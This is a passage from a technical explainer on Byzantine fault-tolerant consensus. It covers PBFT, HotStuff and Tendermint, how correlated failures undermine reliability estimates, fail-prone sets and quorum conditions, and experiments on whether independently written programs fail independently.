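In the third situation, P cannot tell that it isn't in the first, so it decides 0. R likewise decides 1. Q doesn't need to forge anything, because it signs both sets of messages with its own keys. P and R could expose Q by comparing what they received, but their messages to each other arrive after they have decided. The signed-message procedure avoids this by making every lieutenant wait until no more messages can arrive, but under partial synchrony a node never knows when that is.

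### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance with four nodes

Castro and Liskov turned these ideas into a protocol fast enough for ordinary services, usually known as PBFT after the title of their paper. It uses state machine replication, which Schneider described, where every replica runs the same program on the same requests in the same order. The order can change the result. If an account holds £1,000, paying in £100 and then adding 10% interest gives £1,210, while adding the interest first gives £1,200. PBFT has to give every request a sequence number that all the healthy replicas accept.

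One replica is the leader, or "primary" in Castro and Liskov's terms, and the others are backups. For example, a system might have four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, with replica 0 as leader and at most one faulty. A client sends the leader a request to deposit £100, and the next free sequence number is 7.

1. **Pre-prepare.** The leader tells the backups that the deposit is number 7. A backup accepts this unless it has already accepted a different request as number 7 from the same leader.
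2. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the proposal announces this to all the other replicas. A replica has "prepared" the deposit once it holds the leader's proposal and matching announcements from two backups, which may include its own. Three of the four replicas, a quorum, have then backed the number.
3. **Commit.** Each replica that has prepared the deposit announces this too. Once a replica has three such announcements, again including its own, it carries out the deposit as soon as it has finished requests 1 to 6.

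Each replica then replies directly to the client, which accepts a result once two replicas have reported it. At most one replica is faulty, so at least one of the two is healthy. If replica 3 crashes, the other three can still complete every step.

The prepare phase guards against a leader that sends conflicting proposals. Suppose the leader, replica 0, assigns number 7 to the deposit in its messages to replicas 1 and 2, but to the interest payment in its message to replica 3. The deposit can get support from replicas 0, 1 and 2, while the interest payment can get it only from replicas 0 and 3, which is one too few.

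The commit phase is needed because the leader may change. Suppose the replicas skipped it and carried out requests as soon as they had prepared them. Replica 2 prepares the deposit and carries it out while replicas 1 and 3 are still waiting for late messages. Replica 1 then becomes leader and collects reports of what the others have prepared. It receives one from replica 3, which has prepared nothing, and one from the faulty replica 0, which omits the deposit. Counting its own, replica 1 has the three reports it needs, so it gives number 7 to the interest payment, even though replica 2 has already used that number for the deposit.

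With the commit phase, replica 2 would first have needed three announcements, at least two of which would have come from healthy replicas that had prepared the deposit. A new leader must collect reports from three of the four replicas, so at least one report must come from one of those healthy replicas.

### Replacing a faulty leader

A faulty leader can stop sending messages or ignore a particular client, so a client that gets no answer soon enough sends its request to all the replicas. The backups pass the request on to the leader, and each starts a timer. If a backup's timer runs out before it has carried out the request, the backup stops working with the current leader and calls for a new one. The backup also sends the signed messages that prove which requests it has prepared, so a faulty replica cannot invent a prepared request.

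Leadership passes in a fixed order, so replica 1 follows replica 0. Once replica 1 has calls from two other replicas, it adds its own and sends all three to the group with a list of proposals. For each number still in doubt, it must propose a request that a replica has proved it prepared. If several requests qualify, it chooses the one prepared under the most recent leader, and if none do, it proposes an empty request. The backups repeat this calculation from the same three calls and reject the new leader if its proposals don't match their result.

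A lone faulty backup can't force a change of leader, because at least f + 1 replicas have to call for one. But a slow network can, because the timers expire whether the leader is faulty or just slow. If the replicas fail to make progress under the new leader, they double the waiting time before trying the next, so the timeout eventually exceeds the real delay unless delays keep growing just as fast. Leaders take turns in a fixed order, so a healthy one gets its turn after at most f faulty ones in a row. PBFT relies on timing only to make progress, so a badly chosen timeout can slow the system down but won't cause replicas to produce conflicting results.

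In Castro and Liskov's tests, a replicated file service was only 3% slower than a standard service running on one machine, although the software they tested did not yet replace leaders. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) reports results from 2% faster to 24% slower, depending on the comparison. The later version also restores each replica periodically, even if nobody suspects it is faulty, so the limit of f faults applies to a window that may last only a few minutes rather than to the system's whole lifetime.

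### Reducing the cost of agreement

When all the replicas are healthy, ordering one request in PBFT takes 2n(n − 1) messages between them, counting each recipient separately. That makes 24 messages for four replicas and 480 for the sixteen needed to tolerate five faults. OM(5) would send almost four million messages with sixteen replicas. But PBFT's message count still grows with the square of n, so a hundred replicas would exchange 19,800 messages for each request, and replacing a leader requires even more communication.

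In HotStuff, a protocol from 2018, replicas send their votes only to the leader. The leader then combines n − f votes into a single certificate and broadcasts it, according to *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus*. Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018) report in *HotStuff* that communication grows only in proportion to n, even when a leader fails. In the established system they compared it with, the communication needed to replace a leader grew with the cube of n. To achieve this, HotStuff adds a third round of voting to the usual two, according to *Fast-HotStuff* (2020).

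Many blockchains now use Byzantine protocols among nodes called validators. In a proof-of-stake chain, each validator deposits money as a stake, and its vote counts in proportion to that deposit. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) surveys research on one such protocol, Tendermint, which has run the Cosmos Hub blockchain since 2019. A new block of transactions needs votes carrying more than two-thirds of the total stake in each of two rounds, which correspond to PBFT's prepare and commit. The guarantee holds while faulty validators control less than a third of the stake, regardless of how many validators are faulty.

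Tendermint changes leader after every attempt to agree on a block, so it needs no separate procedure for removing a faulty one. It doesn't reduce communication the way HotStuff does, because validators relay votes from neighbour to neighbour and each counts them itself, instead of a leader collecting them. To deter cheating, Tendermint takes part of a validator's deposit if its signatures prove that it cast two conflicting votes in the same round.

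Other recent designs improve on one measure but do worse on another. *QScale* (2025), intended for groups of hundreds or thousands of nodes, reduces each node's expected communication so that it grows with the square root of n, but has a small probability of failure. *Fast Tendermint* (2026) drops one of the two rounds of voting but requires n > 5f, so tolerating a single fault takes six nodes. Its designers have not yet built and tested a full version.

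### Agreement on an operation does not make it right

All these protocols settle the order of operations, but state machine replication also requires every healthy replica to get the same result from the same request. Ordinary programs often don't meet this requirement. A file server, for instance, records when a file last changed by reading its own clock. Four replicas would read slightly different times, so their records would differ even though none of them was faulty.

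In Castro and Liskov's file service, the leader proposes a time and the replicas agree on it along with the request. If the proposed time isn't later than the latest one already used, they replace it with a time just after that one. This rule keeps the times in order and the replicas identical, but it alone would not stop a faulty leader from dating a file a century ahead. For services that need more protection, Castro and Liskov suggest that the leader collect signed values from 2f + 1 replicas and that all replicas use a value such as the median. At most f of the collected values can be false, so the median can't fall outside the range of values from healthy replicas.

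The ordering protocol does not check whether an operation is sensible. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file, and the replicas will all store the same garbage. The service can check whether the client has permission to write to the file, but not whether the contents are any good. Tendermint explicitly separates ordering from validity. The protocol orders the transactions, while a separate application executes them and supplies the rule for which blocks are valid. Since all the validators apply the same rule, a mistake in it can lead them all to approve a bad block.

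The same limit applies to inputs, since processors can agree on a broken radar's false report. Extra radars can outvote the broken one, but Lamport and colleagues point out that the processors must still agree on what each radar reported, or they may reach different conclusions from the same instruments. They also note that majority voting assumes that all non-faulty processors produce the same output. Processors running identical programs with the same mistake meet that assumption, so voting doesn't catch the mistake.

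Suppose the bank's program wrongly adds the interest twice. After the deposit and the interest payment, all four replicas report a balance of £1,331 instead of £1,210. The client needs only two matching replies, so it accepts the wrong balance. Castro and Liskov count a replica as non-faulty if it follows the protocol. By their definition there are no faults and the guarantee holds, because the group behaves exactly like one computer running that program, including its error. Schneider counts a replica as faulty if it departs from its specification, so by his definition all four replicas are faulty, in a system built to tolerate one. Castro and Liskov assume that nodes fail independently, and they recommend running different implementations of the service on different nodes to make that assumption more realistic.

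## Where does independence enter a guarantee that already allows collusion?

In describing PBFT's setting, Castro and Liskov write, "We assume independent node failures." Two paragraphs later, they allow for an attacker who coordinates the faulty nodes and delays the healthy ones to do the most damage. These assumptions seem to contradict each other, since nodes under one attacker's control hardly act independently.

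PBFT assumes that nodes become faulty independently, but it lets an attacker control what they do afterwards. Its proof uses only the number of faulty nodes, whatever caused the faults.

### What the theorem assumes and what the designer assumes

Researchers often describe independence as part of the theorem. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) argues that protocols that tolerate up to f faults implicitly assume that faults are independent. *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models* (Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring) calls this assumption a major limitation of threshold models, which restrict how many nodes may be faulty but not which ones.

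Taken literally, this is a mistake. Warns and colleagues themselves define a threshold model as one in which any set of up to t nodes may fail, and the model contains no probabilities. Suppose two of seven nodes share a power supply and always fail together. Their failures are perfectly correlated, yet a protocol that tolerates two faults among seven nodes still meets its guarantee whenever the power goes off.

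But anyone who relies on the system also wants to know how often it will fail. For that, the designer has to estimate how likely it is that more than f nodes will be faulty at once. Assuming that nodes fail independently makes this easy to calculate. If failures are correlated, the theorem still holds, but the estimate can be badly wrong. Frank and colleagues are right that no deployed protocol offers more than a probabilistic guarantee, because there is always some chance that the faults will exceed f.

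The precautions that Castro and Liskov recommend all support the estimate. Besides its own implementation of the service, each node should have a different operating system, its own root password (the one that gives complete control of a machine) and its own administrator. Otherwise an attacker could take over several nodes by stealing one shared password or exploiting one shared bug. To get different implementations, Castro and Liskov suggest deriving variants from a single code base, buying operating systems from different vendors if there are only a few nodes, or, for some services, using N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same specification. N-version programming achieves independence only if the teams make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if some inputs are hard for every team. Researchers describe this possibility with a "difficulty function".

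### From a failure probability to f

The usual way to choose f starts with the probability p that a single node fails during some period, such as the time between repairs. Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, trace the practice back to SIFT, the flight-computer project where the generals' problem arose. If n nodes fail independently, the probability that no more than f of them fail is

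P(f) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to f

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i nodes fail, and the rest of the term is the probability that those nodes fail and the others don't. The designer sets a target reliability and takes the smallest f that meets it.

Suppose there are seven nodes and p is 0.01. The probability is 93.2% that none fails, 99.80% that at most one fails, and 99.997% that at most two fail. A target of 99.9% therefore requires f = 2, and seven nodes are just enough, since 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. A target of 99.999% requires f = 3 and so at least ten nodes. The designer must then repeat the calculation for ten, because a larger group has more nodes that can fail.

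With four nodes and f = 1, the probability of exceeding the limit is

1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.00059

This is about 5.9 in 10,000. With seven nodes and f = 2, it is about 3.4 in 100,000. Frank and colleagues get the same results for PBFT, reporting 99.94% reliability with four nodes and 99.997% with seven. They also assume independence here to keep the calculation simple.

Having more than f failures removes the guarantee but doesn't always cause a disagreement. Frank and colleagues work out exactly when PBFT is safe, and only Byzantine nodes count as failures in their conditions. If two of four replicas crash, the other two can't form a quorum of three, so the service stops but its replicas don't disagree. Adding a fifth node leaves f at 1 but raises the quorum size to four. Any two quorums then share at least three nodes, so two Byzantine nodes can't make up the whole overlap. At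 p = 0.01, this makes a safety failure up to 60 times less likely than with four nodes, although the service becomes 1.67 times as likely to stop.

### A shared cause sets a floor

Now suppose that a tenth of each node's failures come from a cause that disables every node at once, such as a bug in a program they all run. Each node still fails with a total probability of 0.01. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.001, and each node fails separately with probability just over 0.009.

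Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. The factor β is the share of a node's failures that come from the common cause, in this case 0.1. If f is less than n, the common cause always exceeds the limit, so

P(more than f fail) = βp + (1 − βp) × P(more than f fail separately)

| Nodes | f | All failures independent | A tenth from a shared cause | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.9 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 2.5 times |
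| 7 | 2 | 3.4 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 30 times |
| 10 | 3 | 2.0 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 500 times |

If failures are independent, going from four nodes to ten makes exceeding the limit about 300 times less likely. With the shared cause, the same six extra nodes reduce the probability by only a third, and almost all of that reduction comes from the first three. The probability can't fall below βp, or 1 in 1,000, however many nodes the designer adds. The designer can lower this floor only by making the nodes more reliable or giving them less in common. Even if only a hundredth of failures had a shared cause, the floor would be 1 in 10,000, about three times the probability for seven nodes with independent failures.

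Assuming that failures are independent overstates the reliability of a large group more than that of a small one, which matters for some of the savings that Frank and colleagues propose. They find that with Raft, the crash-tolerant protocol, nine nodes that each fail 8% of the time are as reliable as three that each fail 1% of the time, at 99.97%. If the less reliable machines cost a tenth as much, the nine would cost about a third as much as the three.

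But the floor rises with p. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the three good nodes have a 1.2 in 1,000 chance of losing their majority, and the nine cheap ones have an 8.2 in 1,000 chance. The cheaper group is nearly seven times as likely to fail. Adding a fifth PBFT node also helps less, reducing safety failures by about a third instead of 60-fold.

Frank and colleagues also suggest storing data on far fewer nodes than a conventional quorum requires. In their example, a hundred nodes each fail with a probability of 10%, and ten of them hold the latest data. Ten or more nodes will fail about half the time, but if failures are independent, the chance that all ten nodes holding the data fail is only one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). If just a hundredth of each node's failures came from a cause that disabled them all, the chance of losing the data would be 1 in 1,000, ten million times higher.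 Frank and colleagues discuss correlated faults at length and call modelling them an open challenge. They note that the Markov models engineers normally use for storage systems can't represent failures that depend on one another. Until designers can model these failures, they can rely on the smaller number of nodes only where they have good evidence of independence.

### Why pairwise correlation isn't enough

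Correlation between two nodes is easier to measure than the chance that many fail at once. If each node fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two nodes each fail with probability p, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The correlation coefficient, ρ, is 0 if the nodes fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The first term is the probability under independence, and the second is what correlation adds. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the probability that both nodes fail is 0.00109.

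For two nodes, p and ρ settle the matter. For larger groups they don't, because they say nothing about how often a third node fails along with the first two. Consider three systems of seven nodes, each designed for f = 2. In all three, each node fails with a probability of 0.01 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. They differ in how the failures group together:

| How nodes fail | Two particular nodes both fail | More than two nodes fail |
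|---|---|---|
| Singly or in pairs | 1.09 in 1,000 | never |
| Singly or all seven at once | 1.09 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| Singly or in threes | 1.09 in 1,000 | 7.6 in 1,000 |

The first system might have a separate component for each pair of nodes, and a component's failure would disable only its pair. Failures in this system never exceed the limit. In the third system, every set of three nodes is equally likely to fail, and failures exceed the limit about seven times as often as in the second.

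The order changes if the protocol tolerates only one fault. The first system then exceeds the limit with a probability of 23 in 1,000, because the failure of any of the 21 pairs of nodes is enough. The second system's probability is still 1.1 in 1,000. An engineer who knew only p and ρ could not tell which system was safer, or whether either was safe enough. To calculate the risk, the engineer needs the probability of each number of simultaneous failures, or a model of their causes from which to derive those probabilities. The beta-factor model is one such model, and it assumes that a shared cause always disables every node.

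### When one faulty node is enough

Correlation can also make a system safer. PBFT protects the consistency of data but not its secrecy. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty replica may leak information to an attacker, and that there is no general way to prevent this because replicas need to read the data to work with it. If a hundred replicas hold the same secret, one faulty replica is enough to reveal it, so for a given chance of each replica failing, the secret is safer when replicas tend to fail together than when they fail independently.

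Suppose again that each of 100 replicas becomes faulty with a probability of 0.01. The probability that at least one becomes faulty is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, if they fail independently, and 1% if they always fail together. The average number of faulty replicas is one in both cases, but correlation concentrates the faults into fewer occasions, so there are more occasions with no fault.

For agreement, the effect is the opposite. A hundred nodes can tolerate 33 faults, and independent failures practically never produce the 34 needed to exceed that limit.

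| What causes the harm | Independent failures | A tenth from a shared cause | All failures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one faulty node | 63% | 60% | 1% |
| More than 33 faulty nodes | about 3 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.1% | 1% |

Whether correlation is good or bad therefore depends on how many faults the task can tolerate. Running a hundred different implementations makes it harder to corrupt a third of the nodes, but it also gives a thief who needs only one node a hundred different programs to search for a vulnerability.

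Castro and Liskov mention secret sharing as a partial remedy. It splits a secret into pieces so that nobody can read it without several of them. A single leaked piece is then harmless, but correlated failures become dangerous again because a thief has to compromise several nodes. They think the technique could protect data that the replicas store or pass on without interpreting it.

### Listing the sets that may fail together

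A threshold treats every combination of f nodes alike, although three servers on one power supply are much more likely to fail together than three in different countries. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) replace the number f with a list of fail-prone sets, each containing nodes that the designer accepts may all be faulty at once. They assume that at any time, some set on the list contains all the faulty nodes. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) still uses essentially the same definition.

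Malkhi and Reiter had correlated failures in mind, such as an attacker capturing servers that are close together or have the same administrator, or breaking into servers with identical hardware and software. A fail-prone set could also be all the machines with one operating system or all the AI agents from one model family.

In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, Hirt and Maurer developed the same idea for cryptography, where several parties compute something from their private data without revealing it to one another. They called the list an adversary structure. If the corrupt parties follow the protocol but pool what they learn, a perfectly secure computation is possible exactly when no two sets on the list together cover all the parties. If the corrupt parties may also deviate from the protocol, it is possible exactly when no three sets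 do.

The three-set condition also replaces the one-third limit for Byzantine nodes. As *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) puts it, no three fail-prone sets may together cover the whole system. Malkhi and Reiter state it for quorums of nodes that store signed data. The quorums have to meet two requirements:

- **Availability.** Whichever fail-prone set is faulty, some quorum has no members in it, so the system can carry on.
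- **Consistency.** The nodes that two quorums have in common never all lie in one fail-prone set, so at least one of them is healthy.

Suppose three fail-prone sets, A, B and C, cover all the nodes. Availability requires a quorum that avoids A and another that avoids B. Any node in both quorums is outside A and B, so it must be in C. But all of C may be faulty, so the two quorums may have no healthy node in common, which breaks the consistency requirement.

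If no three fail-prone sets together cover all the nodes, the nodes outside each fail-prone set can serve as a quorum. The quorums for two sets A and B share every node that is in neither set. For any fail-prone set C, at least one of those shared nodes is also outside C, so both requirements hold.

The familiar limit, n > 3f, follows if the list contains every set of f nodes. Three such sets cover at most 3f nodes, so they can cover the whole system exactly when n is 3f or less.

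The condition applies to agreement as well as storage. In their 1980 proof, Pease and colleagues divided the processors into three groups and assumed only that any one group could be entirely faulty. The proof therefore rules out agreement through unsigned messages whenever three fail-prone sets cover the nodes, whatever their sizes. According to Warns and colleagues, the condition is also sufficient for agreement when message delays have a known limit. Storing unsigned data requires a stronger condition because a reader also has to distinguish genuine values from invented ones. Malkhi and Reiter show that no four fail-prone sets may cover the nodes, which gives n > 4f for a plain threshold.

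### Three groups or four

Suppose nine nodes form three groups of three, and each group can fail as a whole because its members share a building. The three groups together cover all nine nodes, so no Byzantine protocol can guarantee agreement if messages can be late, even though nine nodes are more than enough to tolerate any two faults. Adding a fourth group of three makes agreement possible, because no three groups then cover all the nodes.

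Adding nodes to the three existing groups would not help, because the three groups would still cover the system even if each had a thousand members. Malkhi and Reiter treat each group as a single large node. With four groups, a quorum needs only one representative from each of three. If nodes fail only as whole groups, and only one group fails at a time, the other members of each group are redundant.

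Nodes also fail individually, and a list of only the four groups would not cover simultaneous faults in two of them. With twelve nodes in four equal groups, the designer can avoid this problem by listing every set of three nodes, which includes the groups themselves. This is an ordinary threshold of f = 3, which twelve nodes are enough to support.

The probabilities also differ between three groups and four. Suppose a hundred nodes are spread as evenly as possible over one or more software platforms. Each platform has a 0.001 probability of a bug disabling all its nodes, independently of the other platforms. Nodes also fail individually, so each node's total failure probability is 0.01, as before. The protocol tolerates 33 faults.

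| Platforms | Nodes on each | More than 33 nodes fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.0 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 33 or 34 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 25 | 6 in 1,000,000 |

Splitting the nodes across two or three platforms can cause the fault limit to be exceeded more often than running them all on one. A second platform doubles the risk, because a bug in either platform is enough to exceed the limit. With three platforms, the risk is almost as high. One platform has 34 nodes, so its bug alone exceeds the limit of 33. A bug in either of the others disables exactly 33 nodes, and there is a 45% chance that at least one node elsewhere has failed too. With four platforms, one bug disables only 25 nodes and the system can tolerate eight more faults, so exceeding the limit almost always takes two bugs at once.

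### What the list saves, and what it leaves out

Junqueira and Marzullo describe two common methods for handling correlated failures without fail-prone sets. Designers can find the shared causes and redesign the system to remove them. Or they can work out how many nodes might plausibly fail together, set the threshold to that number and buy enough nodes to tolerate it. The second method again shows that a threshold does not require independence, but it can be expensive.

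Suppose that four nodes share a power supply, and that any two nodes may fail for unrelated reasons. A threshold would need f = 4 and therefore thirteen nodes. A list of the sets that may fail together can instead contain that particular group of four and every pair of nodes. Any three sets on this list cover at most 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 nodes, so nine nodes are enough. The quorums then differ in size, since the five nodes on other power supplies form a quorum and so do any seven nodes.

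Nine nodes are enough, instead of thirteen, because the list leaves out some combinations of faults. Thirteen nodes would survive any four faults, but the only four-node failure the nine can survive is that of the four nodes on the shared supply. The nine also have no guarantee if that supply fails while one of the other five nodes is faulty. Whether that is acceptable depends on its probability, which the designer still has to estimate before drawing up the list.

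*Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) describes a design that allows for both kinds of failure at once. Nodes have attributes, such as location or operating system, and all the nodes with the same value of an attribute may fail together. For a given attribute, one fail-prone set can contain all the nodes with fewer than a third of the values, plus fewer than a sixth of the nodes with each of the other values. Three such sets can't cover the system, because there is always at least one value that none of them covers completely, and together they contain less than half of that value's nodes (3 × 1/6).

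### Cores and survivor sets

Junqueira and Marzullo define a core as a set of nodes in which the probability that at least one member survives reaches a target R, but would fall below R if any member were removed. R is high enough that the designer can ignore the possibility of every member failing at once. A survivor set is a minimal set that includes at least one member of every core, meaning that no node can be removed without missing some core. They assume that in every run, all the members of some survivor set stay healthy.

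Their example has six computers. Two are robust machines at different sites with different managers. The other four are in one room under one manager, and if one of them crashes, they all do. A core consists of both robust machines and any one of the four. A second machine from the room would add nothing, because it would crash along with the first. The three survivor sets are the first robust machine alone, the second robust machine alone, and the four machines in the room together.

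With a plain threshold, every set of f + 1 nodes is a core and every set of n − f nodes is a survivor set. Junqueira and Marzullo conjecture that designers can adapt many existing protocols by replacing sets of those sizes with cores and survivor sets, though the adapted protocols may be slower. The nodes outside a survivor set form a fail-prone set, meaning that they may all fail. Warns and colleagues prove that adversary structures, fail-prone sets, and cores and survivor sets are equally expressive, so designers can convert a protocol for any of these models to the others.

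Knowing the cores can also make a protocol faster. In the six-computer example, up to five machines may crash, and a protocol based on that number would need correspondingly many rounds. Junqueira and Marzullo's protocol for crash faults lets the three members of one core exchange values while the other machines listen, so the number of rounds depends on the size of the core. They also find that when failures are correlated, tolerating Byzantine faults can take more rounds than tolerating crashes, even though the worst case is the same for both under a plain threshold.

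The six computers can agree despite these failures only because the failures are crashes and message delays have a known limit. If the faults were Byzantine, agreement would be impossible because two of the fail-prone sets together cover all six computers. One set consists of the first robust machine and the four in the room, and the other consists of the second robust machine and the same four.

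None of these models can express a dependence that runs in only one direction. Warns and colleagues describe a server whose clients download and run its code. An attacker who controls the server can easily take over the clients, but taking over a client does not give him control of the server, because the server checks every request. The older models can list the server and clients as a set that may fail together, but they must then also allow for the server failing alone. Warns and colleagues add a model that can express directed dependence. They show how to run an ordinary protocol among the nodes whose failures have no such direction, then send the result to the other nodes. For some arrangements, this avoids the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues.

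All these methods need accurate information about what the nodes have in common. Junqueira and Marzullo assume that designers already know the cores, perhaps from a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to bring down a system. A designer who doesn't know about a shared bug will leave it off the list, and the protocol then guarantees nothing when the bug causes failures. If every node has the bug, knowing about it is not enough, because the list must then include the set of all nodes. That set covers the whole system by itself, so no choice of quorums can meet the three-set condition.

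## Do separately written programs fail independently?

In N-version programming, which Castro and Liskov suggest for some services, separate teams write programs without consulting each other. The system runs all the programs on every input, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Testing alone cannot establish very high reliability. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calculates that a program must handle about 46,000 test cases without a failure before engineers can be 99% confident that it fails in no more than one case in 10,000. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours of flight, which by the same calculation would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours to confirm. Independence seems to offer a way round this, because two programs that each fail once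 in 10,000 cases would fail together only once in 100 million if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli object in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates either. At higher rates, though, researchers can test the assumption directly. The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

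### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students in senior and graduate computing classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program. The task came from an aerospace company and represented part of an anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points from a radar, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, so Knight and Leveson had already cleared up ambiguities in the specification.

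The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Every program got a different set, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases. Each program produced 241 results per case, and they counted it as failing a case if any result differed from that of a 28th program, a reference version that had already been through several million tests. Each case represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million cases would cover about twenty years of service.

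Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and even the worst was right on 99%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these cases, three on 343, four on 242, and five or more on 119, including two cases on which eight failed.

Some joint failures would occur by chance even if the programs failed independently. To find out how many, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and calculated the probability P that two or more programs fail on the same case:

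P(none fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Over n cases, the expected number of joint failures is nP. They compared this with the observed number, K, using the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

which measures the gap in standard deviations. The programs' failure rates imply about 126 joint failures, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed 1,255 gives a z of 100.51, when anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

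The gap is even wider for larger groups of programs. If programs with the same failure rates failed independently, three or more should fail together less than once in a million cases, but they did so 704 times.

### Mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them affected more than one program. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so they did not come from students at one university copying each other or having had the same teachers. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

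Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons of limited precision, and the cosine changes very little near 0°. The cosine of 0° is 1 and the cosine of 1° is 0.99985, so the program can treat the cosines of two different angles as equal. This mistake caused each of the four programs to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused more than one of them to fail on the same case only eight times.

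Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 180° (if the chosen point is in the middle) or 0° (if it is at an end). More than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in every case where the second did.

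Programs that share the same mistake can therefore differ greatly in how much their failures overlap. Knight and Leveson later reported that programs had also failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. A list of shared bugs is therefore a poor guide to how often programs fail together, which also depends on how hard each input is to handle correctly.

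### Independent work and unequal difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs can fail together even if their programmers have no influence on one another. They consider the population of programs that might be written for a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on x. They call θ the "intensity of coincident errors", and it is also known as the difficulty function.

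Suppose two programs are drawn separately. On a particular input x, they both fail with probability θ(x)². For an input X chosen at random, the probability is the average of that quantity:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var θ(X)

Here p, the average of θ, is the probability that a single random program fails. If failures were independent, only the p² term would remain. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard. If some are harder than others, learning that one program has failed makes it more likely that the input was hard, and therefore that the other program has failed too.

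For example, suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no program fails on them. On each of the remaining 1%, a tenth of all programs fail.

- One program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 1,000 times in a million.
- If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million (0.001²).
- They actually fail together 100 times in a million (0.01 × 0.1²), and the variance accounts for 99 of those.

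A majority vote among three such programs is wrong 280 times in a million, less than a third as often as a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would be wrong only three times in a million.

In Eckhardt and Lee's own example, which is milder on average, a single program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. Having five programs vote would reduce the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence model predicts a more than 100,000-fold reduction. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen programs, not the five that the independence model predicts.

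Adding programs can even make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of all programs fail on an input, a larger group is more likely to contain a majority that fails on it. Suppose one input in 1,000 is like this and no program fails on the rest. In a million inputs, a single program fails 600 times on average, and a majority vote of three fails 648 times. As the group grows, the number of failures approaches 1,000, because the majority is almost certain to be wrong on each of the difficult inputs.

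Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that might be drawn, so a particular pair may do much better. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, but a designer would need to test both thoroughly to know this about them.

### When different methods help

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs developed by different methods. Suppose method A produces programs with difficulty function θA, and method B produces programs with difficulty function θB. If one program comes from each, then

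P(both fail) = E[θA(X)θB(X)] = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood and colleagues describe such negative dependence as even better than independence.

Suppose the hard inputs in the earlier example are of two kinds, each making up 0.5% of all inputs. A fifth of method A's programs fail on each input of the first kind, and none fail on the second. Method B's programs do the reverse. A program from either method still fails 1,000 times in a million. Two programs from method A fail together 200 times in a million (0.005 × 0.2²), but a program from method A and one from method B never fail together. The covariance is minus one in a million, which cancels the product pA × pB.

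A small overlap is enough to lose this advantage. Suppose that 18% of method A's programs and 2% of method B's fail on the first kind of hard input, and that the percentages are reversed for the second. A mixed pair then fails together on 36 inputs in a million. That is far fewer than the 164 for two programs from the same method, but 36 times the number expected under independence. When most inputs are easy for every program, the number expected under independence is so low that two methods can match it only if each method's programs almost never fail on the inputs that are hard for the other's.

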